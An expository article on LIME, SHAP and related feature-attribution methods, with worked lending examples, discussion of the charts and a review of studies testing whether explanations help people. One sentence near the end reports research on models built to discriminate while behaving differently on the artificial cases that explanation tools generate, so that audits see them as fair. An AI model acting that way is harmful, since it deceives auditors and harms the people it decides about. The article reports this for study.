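# SHAP, LIME and other feature attributions: do long lists of contributions help people understand a model?

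## What feature attributions are and how their value to people is tested

A feature attribution is a signed number that measures how far one input to a machine-learning model moved one of its predictions up or down. Companies and researchers use these numbers to explain models that are too complicated to read directly, and LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing them. The results are usually shown in a table or bar chart with one number per input, in the hope that this will help people understand the model or use it better. Showing that it does requires evidence from people, and there is less of that evidence than the popularity of the methods would suggest.

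Consumer lending makes a convenient example. AI of some kind is already common in British finance: the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share of firms using it at 75%. Suppose that one lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will fall behind on repayments. The model's average estimate is 12%. For one applicant it comes out at 31%, and a loan officer opens a chart with these (invented) figures:

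| Feature | This applicant | Attribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | +9 |
| Share of card limit in use | 94% | +8 |
| Time in current job | 5 months | +4 |
| Yearly income | £41,000 | −3 |
| All other features together | | +1 |

A feature is one input to the model, such as income or age. The prediction is the model's output for this applicant, 31%. The baseline is the starting prediction, usually the average over a background dataset such as the lender's past applicants; here it is 12%. SHAP is designed so that the baseline plus the attributions equals the prediction (12 + 9 + 8 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 31), a property researchers call additivity. Income has a minus sign because this applicant's income lowered the prediction. These numbers describe the model's arithmetic and do not show that paying down the card would make this person 8 points less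 likely to fall behind in real life.

The chart is a local explanation, which means it explains a single prediction. A global explanation summarises the model over many predictions, for instance by ranking the features that mattered most across all of last year's applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that local explanations suit someone who needs a justification for a specific decision, such as a rejected loan, and global ones suit someone who wants scientific understanding or is looking for bias. For example, a global ranking with missed payments at the top does little to explain why an applicant who has never missed a payment was rejected.

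These methods give a number to every input, however minor, so if the lender's model takes 120 inputs, the table's last row stands for 116 further attributions. One fact can easily become several inputs. A lender may count missed payments over three, six and twelve months and enter all three counts. A fact with several possible answers, such as type of housing, often enters as a separate yes-or-no column for each answer, and every column gets its own attribution. Software therefore tends to show a top-k list, which keeps only the k features with the largest absolute attributions. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed people charts with 1 to 19 features. A shortened list can leave out a large combined effect, because small contributions add up. For example, 116 attributions of a fifth of a point each,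 all with the same sign, would move the estimate by about 23 points.

### What "help" can mean

A loan officer might use the chart to identify what drove the prediction, to predict what the model will do with other applicants, or to make a better lending decision. A person may be able to do any one of these without being able to do the others.

An officer who reads the top row of the chart can name missed payments as the main driver. But she cannot tell from the chart what the estimate would have been with one missed payment, because it gives the contribution only for this applicant's two missed payments. Another officer, after years of watching the model, may predict its rejections very well from a rule of thumb and still be wrong about why it makes them. Both may go on approving bad loans, because a good decision also depends on knowing when the model is mistaken. An officer who doesn't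 understand the model might notice that the chart lists an income of £41,000 where the payslip shows £14,000, correct the entry, and make a better decision.

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe a similar mismatch when engineers hand over a model. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The people who must act on it want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, or whether they can trust the data sources in all conditions. The paper bases this argument on project experience and the literature, and does not include a measurement of the mismatch.

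People who can predict a model's answers can't always name its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a series of curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley, and a coloured heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without feedback, and then described in their own words what the AI was looking for. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, while nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Among people whose heatmaps were 85% correct, 17 named the rule, but nine of them got fewer than 16 predictions right.

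These counts are small and come from an exploratory analysis. The gap could well be narrower in lending, because a loan officer already has words for income and arrears, whereas an abstract shape is hard to put into words. Still, it seems unsafe to treat a good score on one measure as proof of a good score on the other.

More information about a model does not always lead to better decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. They asked 8,860 adults to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions on five hypothetical credit applications. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had incorrect data, others because its logic was flawed. One group saw only an overview of the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which features were important,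 both kinds of information, or both plus the exact decision rule. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average they judged them less well. The data overview alone led to the best judgments overall, although it made incorrect data harder to spot. None of these explanations was a chart of signed attributions, so the result is not direct evidence against SHAP or LIME.

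It is also a reason to be cautious about questionnaires. Baer and colleagues found the same disconnect between reported understanding and performance in their least accurate condition, where heatmaps overlapped the right stretch by only 55%. Average accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, yet 37% of the group agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### Three levels of evaluation

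Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by how close they come to real use. Their scheme has become standard vocabulary.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead, a program computes a score as a proxy for the explanation's quality. Many such scores are meant to measure faithfulness (also called correctness or fidelity), which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. In a common version, the program removes or alters features one by one, starting with the largest attribution, and records how quickly the model's predictions deteriorate. If the attributions identified the right features, the predictions should get worse early on. These scores take few resources to compute, but Baer and colleagues point out that they vary with how the program alters the features and that different versions can disagree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level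 of evaluation most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model or property that earns a high score. Without those experiments, a high score for the lender's chart doesn't show that any loan officer can use it.

Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task. They are often lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than professionals. In the best-known task, forward simulation, a person sees an input, usually with an explanation, and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers can compare the results with those of people who had no explanation. For the lender, participants might see twenty applicants with their charts and say which ones the model would reject. The task needs careful design, because anyone who has the baseline and a complete additive list can add them up to get the prediction without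 understanding the model. The heatmaps of Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by marking where to look without revealing whether the stretch held a peak or a valley. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a task in which people choose the better of two explanations, and one in which they work out what change to the input would change the output.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in the work it was intended for. In lending, for example, loan officers would decide real applications, and the lender would count later defaults and good customers turned away. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, set four requirements: the real task, with a measure of success that reflects the organisation's goals; real data; users who do the job professionally; and a design that can isolate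 the explanation's effect, with enough cases to detect it. They stress realism because their own fraud-detection trial reversed the favourable conclusion of an earlier, less realistic one.

Studies can easily fail to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it accompanies. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 trial by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation than with neither. The trial had no condition with the prediction alone, so the prediction may account for all of the improvement.

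### Placebo explanations

Even if a study includes a condition where participants see only the prediction, people in the explanation condition may be responding to the presence of an explanation and paying little attention to its content. Researchers can test for this with a placebo explanation, which is random or irrelevant but presented like a real one.

The idea of comparing real explanations with empty ones goes back to a social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, who asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was for a few pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% if they heard "because I have to make copies", which is no reason at all. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same with a mock-up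 of a nutrition app. Three groups of ten saw either no explanations, empty ones (the app needs these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm") or real ones. Trust ratings were similar for empty and real explanations and mostly lower without any. The app also recommended a salad for a person who, as participants knew, disliked salad. Four of ten participants chose it in each group that saw explanations, and nobody did in the group that saw none. With only 30 participants, all from an IT background, the study is suggestive at best, and it concerns trust more than understanding. Still, Eiband and colleagues seem right to recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none.

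A chart of random numbers is the natural placebo for feature attributions. Dinu and colleagues used one in an experiment with 796 online workers, who looked at explanations of two models that priced Airbnb listings and picked the model they thought more accurate. On one version of the data, people with SHAP charts chose correctly 69.5% of the time and people with random charts 60.2%. The content of the SHAP charts therefore accounts for about 9 points, whereas a comparison with the 50% expected from guessing would have attributed almost 20 points to it. On the other version, the figures were 52.6% with SHAP charts and 49.5% with random ones. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random charts simply picked the model with the lower error shown on the screen, which would be right in six of ten cases on the first version and five of ten on the second. This is speculation, but the results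 for random charts fit it closely.

### How often anyone tests explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted such tests across all kinds of explanation method. They worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 papers and found that 16 were off topic, 109 contained no test with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the original set, contained one.

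The 0.7% figure is probably too low. The filter looked for "human" or "user" just before one of a short list of words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview". The list didn't include "study", so the filter would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". The search also left out workshop papers and papers in languages other than English, and the 18,254 papers include some that never aimed to explain anything to a lay reader. Suh and colleagues accept that their criteria are imprecise, but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested with users. It seems reasonable to treat 0.7% as a floor. The two counts cover different sets of papers, but in both, most papers offer no evidence from people.

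Existing tests vary in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of 121 user studies, found that 81 had fewer than 100 participants. Dividing samples of that size into groups limits the differences a study can detect. Baer and colleagues calculated that they needed about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy. At that rate, comparing no explanation, a real one and a placebo would take about 150 people.

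## How LIME and SHAP calculate a list of contributions

LIME and SHAP both run a model on altered copies of a case, with some of the features changed or hidden, and infer from the outputs how much each feature matters. In their basic forms, neither method uses the model's internal workings. They turn the outputs into one number per feature in different ways, so their lists for the same prediction can differ.

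### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model may be very complicated overall and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in that neighbourhood and reports the simple model's weights as the explanation. Formally, it looks for

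ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case to explain, f is the original model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, usually weighted sums. L measures how badly g's outputs match those of f, and πₓ gives more weight to mismatches near x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the number of features with a non-zero weight.

One of the models in the paper sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. To explain its output for a single post, LIME goes through these steps:

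1. It describes the post in terms a person can understand, as a list of words that are each present or absent. The model itself may use something much less readable, such as numerical codes for words.
2. It makes altered copies of the post by keeping a random selection of the words and deleting the rest. The number of words it keeps is also random.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the output, for example the probability that the post is about atheism.
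4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It selects K words using Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. It then fits a weighted sum of those K words to the model's outputs by least squares, so that errors on nearby copies cost more.
6. It reports the K weights. A positive weight means that the word's presence raises the probability.

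The newsgroup model classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME's short list showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who knows what atheism is can see that using "Posting" to identify it won't work on other text.

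The user chooses K, the number of features in LIME's list, before the calculation starts. Ribeiro and colleagues consider a short list essential. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, they think it unreasonable to expect any user to understand it, even if the user can see every weight. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant and left other values to future work, so the paper that popularised these lists did not establish how long they should be. Because LIME fits the weights after it selects the features, the weights in a list made with K = 5 may also differ from those of the top five features in a list made with K = 10.

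A weighted sum can describe some models poorly, even close to the case being explained. LIME can use its altered copies to estimate how well the sum matches the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing that estimate to the user. The terms chosen in the first step also limit what LIME can explain. For images, LIME usually hides patches of similar pixels, so it cannot explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia.

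### SHAP on a model with three features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on a problem in game theory. Several players earn a sum of money together, and each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for dividing the money fairly. SHAP treats the features as the players and uses this rule to divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline among them.

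An invented lending model uses only three features. One applicant has high debt (D), a missed payment (M) and a long time in the same job (J). The table shows how the applicant's predicted risk of falling behind depends on which of these facts the software treats as known.

| Known facts | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| D | 20% |
| M | 16% |
| J | 6% |
| D and M | 50% |
| D and J | 16% |
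| M and J | 12% |
| D, M and J | 46% |

The baseline is 10% and the prediction is 46%, so there are 36 points to divide. One way is to reveal the facts one by one and record each change, but the contributions then depend on the order. If debt comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20% and gets 10 points. The missed payment then raises it to 50% and gets 30, and job tenure lowers it to 46% and gets −4. If the missed payment comes first and debt second, the missed payment gets only 6 points and debt gets 34, because together they raise the risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

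The Shapley value removes the arbitrary choice of order by averaging over all possible orders. With three features there are six.

| Order | D | M | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, J | +10 | +30 | −4 |
| D, J, M | +10 | +30 | −4 |
| M, D, J | +34 | +6 | −4 |
| M, J, D | +34 | +6 | −4 |
| J, D, M | +10 | +30 | −4 |
| J, M, D | +34 | +6 | −4 |
| **Average** | **+22** | **+18** | **−4** |

Every order starts at 10% and ends at 46%, so the changes in each row add up to 36 points, and so do the averages (22 + 18 − 4 = 36). This is why SHAP values are additive. The 22 points for debt are an average of 10 and 34, and no order produces a change of 22.

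### The formula and its three properties

The same calculation for any number of features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The prediction with only the features in S known is v(S), so the second bracket is the change that comes from adding i to the group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For debt, the formula has four terms:

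- Debt comes before both other features in a third of the orders, and changes the risk by 10.
- It comes after only the missed payment in a sixth of them, and changes it by 34.
- It comes after only job tenure in a sixth, and changes it by 10.
- It comes last in a third, and changes it by 34.

The weighted sum is 3⅓ + 5⅔ + 1⅔ + 11⅓ = 22.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by proving that Shapley values are the only solution with three properties within a class they call additive feature attribution methods. These methods explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present, and Lundberg and Lee show that LIME and five other existing methods belong to the class. The first property, local accuracy, is their name for additivity. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution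 increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution must not decrease.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that TreeInterpreter, an earlier tool for decision trees, lacks consistency. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to make a prediction. TreeInterpreter follows a case through those questions and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature that question is about.

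Their example is a tree that scores the risk of a disease. In the first version, people with both fever and cough score 80 and everyone else scores 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. The tree splits on fever first. For a person with both symptoms, the average goes from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. The second version adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. The average now goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough's attribution drops from 40 to 25 even though cough has become more important to the model. With Shapley values, which average over both orders, cough's attribution rises from 30 to 35.

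The uniqueness proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other additive lists if the three properties matter for the task. It doesn't show that an additive list is the best kind of explanation for a reader. The proof also takes v(S) as given, but software can calculate v(S) in several ways.

### Filling in the missing features

Most models need a value for every input, so they cannot make a prediction for a person when only their debt is known. SHAP's general-purpose software simulates a missing feature by substituting the values that feature takes in the background dataset, which also supplies the baseline.

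The eight figures in the example could come from a background of just four people, none of whom has high debt:

| Background applicant | Missed payment | Time in job | Own predicted risk | Risk with high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Short | 20% | 54% |
| 2 | No | Short | 12% | 14% |
| 3 | No | Long | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | No | Long | 4% | 6% |

The model's predictions for the four people average 10%, which is the baseline. To find the risk when only D is known, the program gives all four people the new applicant's high debt, leaves their other features alone and runs the model again. The average is now 20%. The program handles the other combinations the same way, except that there is nothing to fill in when all three facts are known.

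The list therefore depends on which applicants the lender puts in the background. If the lender uses only applicants 3 and 4, perhaps to compare new applicants with its safest customers, the baseline falls to 4% and the attributions become M +24, D +18 and J 0. J is 0 because the applicant and everyone in the background have long job tenure. The model and its prediction haven't changed, but the missed payment has replaced debt at the top of the list. Both lists are calculated correctly. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that different backgrounds define different target values, so the choice of background is part of the question the user is asking.

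Lundberg and Lee define v(S) slightly differently, as the average prediction among cases that share the known values. With only D known, this would be the average among people who really do have high debt, and such people may miss more payments than others. These averages are hard to estimate when there are many features, so Lundberg and Lee allow a simplification that treats the features as independent. Substituting background values relies on this simplification. As a result, the program may run the model on people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

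If the features are independent and the model is a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between its value in this case and its average value. Suppose predicted risk falls by half a point for every £1,000 of income, and the average income is £35,000. An applicant who earns £41,000 gets an attribution of −3 for income, and one who earns £35,000 gets 0, although the model uses income in both predictions.

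LIME's weight for income would need a different reading. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, explain that LIME's weights can be interpreted as rates of change, approximating how sensitive the prediction is to each feature. On that reading, both applicants would have the same weight for income. The SHAP value of 0 would mislead someone who wants to know whether a higher income would lower the risk, while the LIME weight would reveal little about what sets this applicant apart from the average. Both methods' results can be shown in the same kind of bar chart, so readers have to know which method produced it.

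### KernelSHAP

Three features can be known or unknown in eight combinations, and each additional feature doubles that number. The lender's 120 features have about 10³⁶ combinations, and each one requires averaging the model's output over the background. No computer can run the model that many times, so SHAP needs shortcuts.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for use with any model, borrows LIME's approach. It samples groups of known features, fills in the others, runs the model and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. It also forces the fit to equal the baseline when nothing is known and the prediction when everything is known. In place of LIME's weights based on distance, each group S gets the weight

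(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of different groups of that size. The weights are largest for very small and very large groups, where the program has revealed or hidden only a few features and their individual effects are easiest to see. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the regression gives exactly the Shapley values, provided that it includes every group.

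In the three-feature example, SHAP gives each of the six groups between "none" and "all" a weight of ⅓, and the best fit has a constant of 10 and weights of +22, +18 and −4, as before. LIME's weights give a different answer from the same eight predictions. For example, its distance rule can be set to halve a copy's weight for each hidden fact. If every combination appears once, the fit has weights of +26 for debt, +22 for the missed payment and −4 for job tenure, and a constant of about −0.7. These add up to 43.3% instead of 46%. With K = 2, LIME would leave out job tenure. Debt is still at the top and the signs are the same, so the difference might not matter to a reader who only wants the main reasons, but it would matter to one who expects the numbers to account for the whole prediction.

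For a model with many features, KernelSHAP can evaluate only a sample of the groups. By default, SHAP's software evaluates the model 2n + 2,048 times for each prediction, where n is the number of features, not counting the repetitions for different background rows. For 120 features, that is 2,288 evaluations, a tiny fraction of the possible groups. The results are therefore estimates, and Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs can change even which features rank highest.

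Even with sampling, the method takes a lot of computation. Hwang and colleagues used it to explain a model with ten features for 9,000 people, with 100 background rows and 1,024 groups per person. This required more than 900 million evaluations of the model and took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

The software's default setting also limits the length of the list, because since version 0.47.0 KernelSHAP has selected ten top features unless the user changes the setting. In the lender's model, the other 110 features would get an attribution of zero, and the attributions of the ten selected features would add up to the entire difference between baseline and prediction. With this default, KernelSHAP resembles LIME with K = 10, except that the user may not know there is a limit. A reader cannot tell from a zero alone whether the feature has no effect or the selection step dropped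 it.

### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data, such as those built with the popular tool XGBoost, add together the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee developed Tree SHAP, a way to calculate SHAP values for these models without sampling.

When a split in the tree tests a known feature, the algorithm takes the branch that matches the applicant. When the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. These training counts replace the background dataset. Repeating this for every group of known features would still take far too long, so the algorithm goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of all possible groups would reach each branch. It records this separately for each group size because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. Finally, it adds up the attributions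 from all the trees.

For T trees with at most L end points each and a maximum depth of d questions, the work falls from the order of T × L × 2ⁿ to T × L × d², so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of features, n. In a test by Lundberg and colleagues, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees, ten levels of questions and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

This speed made very long lists practical. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) applied the method to three medical datasets with 79, 333 and 2,185 features. They estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce basic explanations for the 333-feature dataset. When a program can quickly calculate thousands of attributions per patient, the length of a list is limited mainly by how much a person can read.

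TreeSHAP calculates exact values, but those values depend on how it treats missing features. SHAP's current software can use the counts of training examples stored in the tree ("tree_path_dependent") or substitute values from a background dataset ("interventional"). shapiq, another library for Shapley-based explanations, offers the same two modes. The two modes can give different lists for the same prediction, each exact for its own treatment of missing features.

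*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.

### The charts that users see

SHAP's software can draw the same attributions in several ways. In a bar chart of the three-feature example, bars extend from a vertical line at zero: 22 points to the right for debt, 18 points to the right for the missed payment, and 4 points to the left for job tenure. The chart can leave out the baseline and the prediction.

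A waterfall plot places the same bars end to end, from the baseline to the prediction. SHAP puts the smallest attribution at the bottom, next to the baseline. Job tenure would lower the risk from 10% to 6%, the missed payment would raise it to 24%, and debt would raise it to 46%. Collaris and colleagues point out that this layout emphasises additivity but also implies a particular order. Readers can easily mistake the intermediate values for predictions. The plot reaches 24% after job tenure and the missed payment, but the model's figure is 12% when only those two facts are known.

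A force plot shows all the contributions on one horizontal scale. Bars that raise the prediction sit to its left, and bars that lower it sit to its right. In the example, a 40-point block for debt and the missed payment would meet a 4-point block for job tenure at 46%. Waterfall and force plots both contain more information than a bar chart, but Collaris and colleagues found no advantage for either when they tested readers.

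The numbers in these charts are often not percentages. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the software explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds by default. The log-odds of a risk p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a risk of 10% becomes −2.2 and a risk of 46% becomes −0.16. Attributions add up on this scale, but they are hard to convert back to percentages. An attribution of +1 raises a risk of 10% to about 23% and a risk of 50% to about 73%. A loan officer who sees "+1" next to missed payments cannot tell how many percentage points it represents without knowing the rest of the calculation.

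The waterfall plot also shortens the list. It has ten rows by default, and if the model has more features, the last row pools those with the smallest attributions. With a full set of attributions for the lender's 120 features, the reader would see nine named features and one bar for the other 111. The pooled bar keeps the total correct, but positive and negative attributions can cancel out within it. For instance, 60 features at +0.5 and 51 at −0.5 would appear as a single bar of +4.5, although together they moved the prediction up by 30 points and down by 25.5. The user can ask for more rows, but all 120 would be slow to read.

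The standard chart for a global view ranks features by their average absolute attribution across all cases. SHAP's documentation gives this as the default for its *bar plot*, again with a maximum of ten bars. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling out, but it also hides whether a feature raises or lowers predictions. These charts are very common. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who had experience with such tools, and all ten used them somewhere in their work.

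Some of those developers knew that the average undervalues features that rarely matter but have a large influence when they do. A past bankruptcy might add 30 points to the predicted risk of one applicant in a hundred and make almost no difference to the rest. Its average contribution would be about 0.3 points, less than that of a feature that moves every applicant by one point. With 120 features, it could easily miss the top ten, even though it decides the outcome for the people it affects.

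SHAP's *beeswarm plot* keeps more of this detail. It has one row per feature and one dot per case. The dot's position shows the attribution, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. The bankruptcies would appear as a few dots far to the right, if the feature is on the chart. By default, the software orders the rows by the same average and shows ten of them, but the user can rank features by their largest attribution instead.

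A scatter plot shows how one feature's attribution varies with its value. SHAP's documentation has an example from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The waterfall plot for one person shows that a capital gain of $2,174 greatly reduced the predicted probability, which seems odd. The scatter plot shows that small capital gains have lower attributions than no gains at all, but it doesn't explain why. Okeson and colleagues note that inspecting such plots one by one becomes too burdensome with hundreds or thousands of features, so developers fall back on the averages.

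## What the mathematics shows a list can and cannot tell its reader

Even a correctly calculated attribution list is only a summary. In the three-feature lending example, SHAP reduces eight predictions to a baseline and three contributions. A very different model can produce the same four numbers, so no reader can tell from the list alone which model produced it.

### Interactions

In that example, SHAP gave high debt +22 points, the missed payment +18 and long job tenure −4. The predicted risk was 20% with high debt alone, 16% with the missed payment alone and 50% with both. The part of the increase that arises only when both occur is

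50 − 20 − 16 + 10 = 24 points

where the last 10 is the baseline, which both the 20 and the 16 include. This is an interaction, an effect that depends on two or more features together. SHAP divides it equally, so debt gets 10 + 12 = 22 and the missed payment gets 6 + 12 = 18. The interaction accounts for 24 of the 40 points in the top two rows, but a reader has no way to see this.

Suppose another lender uses an additive model. It starts at 8%, adds 22 points for high debt and 24 for a missed payment, and subtracts 8 for long job tenure. With the same four background applicants, this model has the same baseline (10%), the same prediction for this applicant (46%) and the same list (+22, +18, −4). The missed payment gets 18 points and not 24 because one of the four background applicants also missed a payment. Yet the two models give very different answers when the applicant's record changes:

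| Record (with long job tenure) | Model with the interaction | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| High debt and a missed payment | 46% | 46% |
| High debt only | 6% | 22% |
| Missed payment only | 12% | 24% |
| Neither | 4% | 0% |

A loan officer who subtracts 18 from 46 would expect a risk of 28% without the missed payment. That estimate is somewhat wrong for the additive model and badly wrong for the other one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the effect of changing one input is only one of the many differences that go into a Shapley value.

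An extreme case is a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and each averages zero, they all get the same attribution, whatever their values. For example, if two features have values of 100 and 0.1, the prediction is 10 and each feature gets +5.

A list could give each interaction its own row. The lending example would then read debt +10, missed payment +6, both together +24, job tenure −4. But a model with 120 features has 7,140 pairs, before counting effects that involve three or more features.

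### What a top-k list leaves out

Even without interactions, shortening a list can remove much of the explanation. Suppose a model has 41 features and puts an applicant's risk at 50%, which is 40 points above a baseline of 10%. The five largest attributions are +7, +5, +4, +3 and +3, a total of +22. The other 36 are +0.5 each, so a top-5 list omits 18 of the 40 points. If the lender rejects everyone above 40%, the five listed features don't account for the rejection, because they raise the risk only to 32%.

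A reader who knows the baseline and the prediction can work out that the listed contributions fall 18 points short, but not how the 36 unlisted features make up the difference. If nine of them add 2 points each and the other 27 add nothing, including those nine would bring the list to 14 features and account for the whole prediction. If all 36 add half a point each, nine more rows would account for only 4.5 of the missing points.

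The omitted features may also be related. If 12 of the 36 are the applicant's card balances for the past 12 months, together they contribute 6 points. This is more than any single feature except the first, but none of them appears on the list.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-one said the set of top features was the most critical information they relied on. They typically looked at the top five to ten.

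### Correlated features and the choice of baseline

Real features often overlap, and the overlap can change the whole list. Kumar and colleagues analyse the simplest case, an exact copy of a feature. In the lending example without job tenure, debt gets +22 and the missed payment +18. Suppose the data also contains a second column that records the same missed payment. If the software follows Lundberg and Lee's original definition, it averages the prediction over people who share the known facts, so knowing one column gives the same average as knowing both.

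The new list is debt +26 and +7 for each of the two missed-payments columns. Debt now comes after at least one of those columns in two-thirds of the orders instead of half, so it gets the larger change of 34 points more often. Predictions for real applicants haven't changed, but debt now looks almost four times as important as anything else on the list, and missed payments have lost 4 points in total.

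If the model ignores the extra column, software that fills in values from a background dataset instead gives that column zero, and the list stays at +22 and +18. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22, because each has serious problems.

Averaging over similar people can give credit to a feature the model never uses, if that feature carries information about features the model does use. This might help an auditor who suspects that postcode is standing in for race, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this effect in a simple model of how diabetes progresses. The data had ten features for 442 patients, and the model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven still got nonzero attributions.

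The same approach fails when values are very precise. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. No two patients now shared an exact value, so the first feature in any order was enough to identify the patient and got all the credit. Averaging over patients with nearly the same values reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be.

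Filling in background values avoids these two problems but creates unrealistic cases. The model never saw such cases in training, so its outputs for them may have little to do with what it learned, but those outputs still count towards the attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models to exploit this weakness. The models discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair.

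The baseline is also a choice. Comparing the applicant only with the lender's safest customers, for example, ranked the missed payment above debt. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest making such choices deliberately. If the comparison applicant has the same age as the real one, age gets a contribution of zero, and the list contains only things the applicant could change. They admit that this gives people more to think about, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly best.

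Because so many versions are available, the proof that Shapley values are unique is a weaker reason to use them than it sounds. Sundararajan and Najmi compare two methods on a model that adds two features and cubes the sum. When the features are 5 and 1 and the baseline is zero, the model predicts 216. Shapley values attribute 170 to the first feature and 46 to the second, while Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of reasonable properties.

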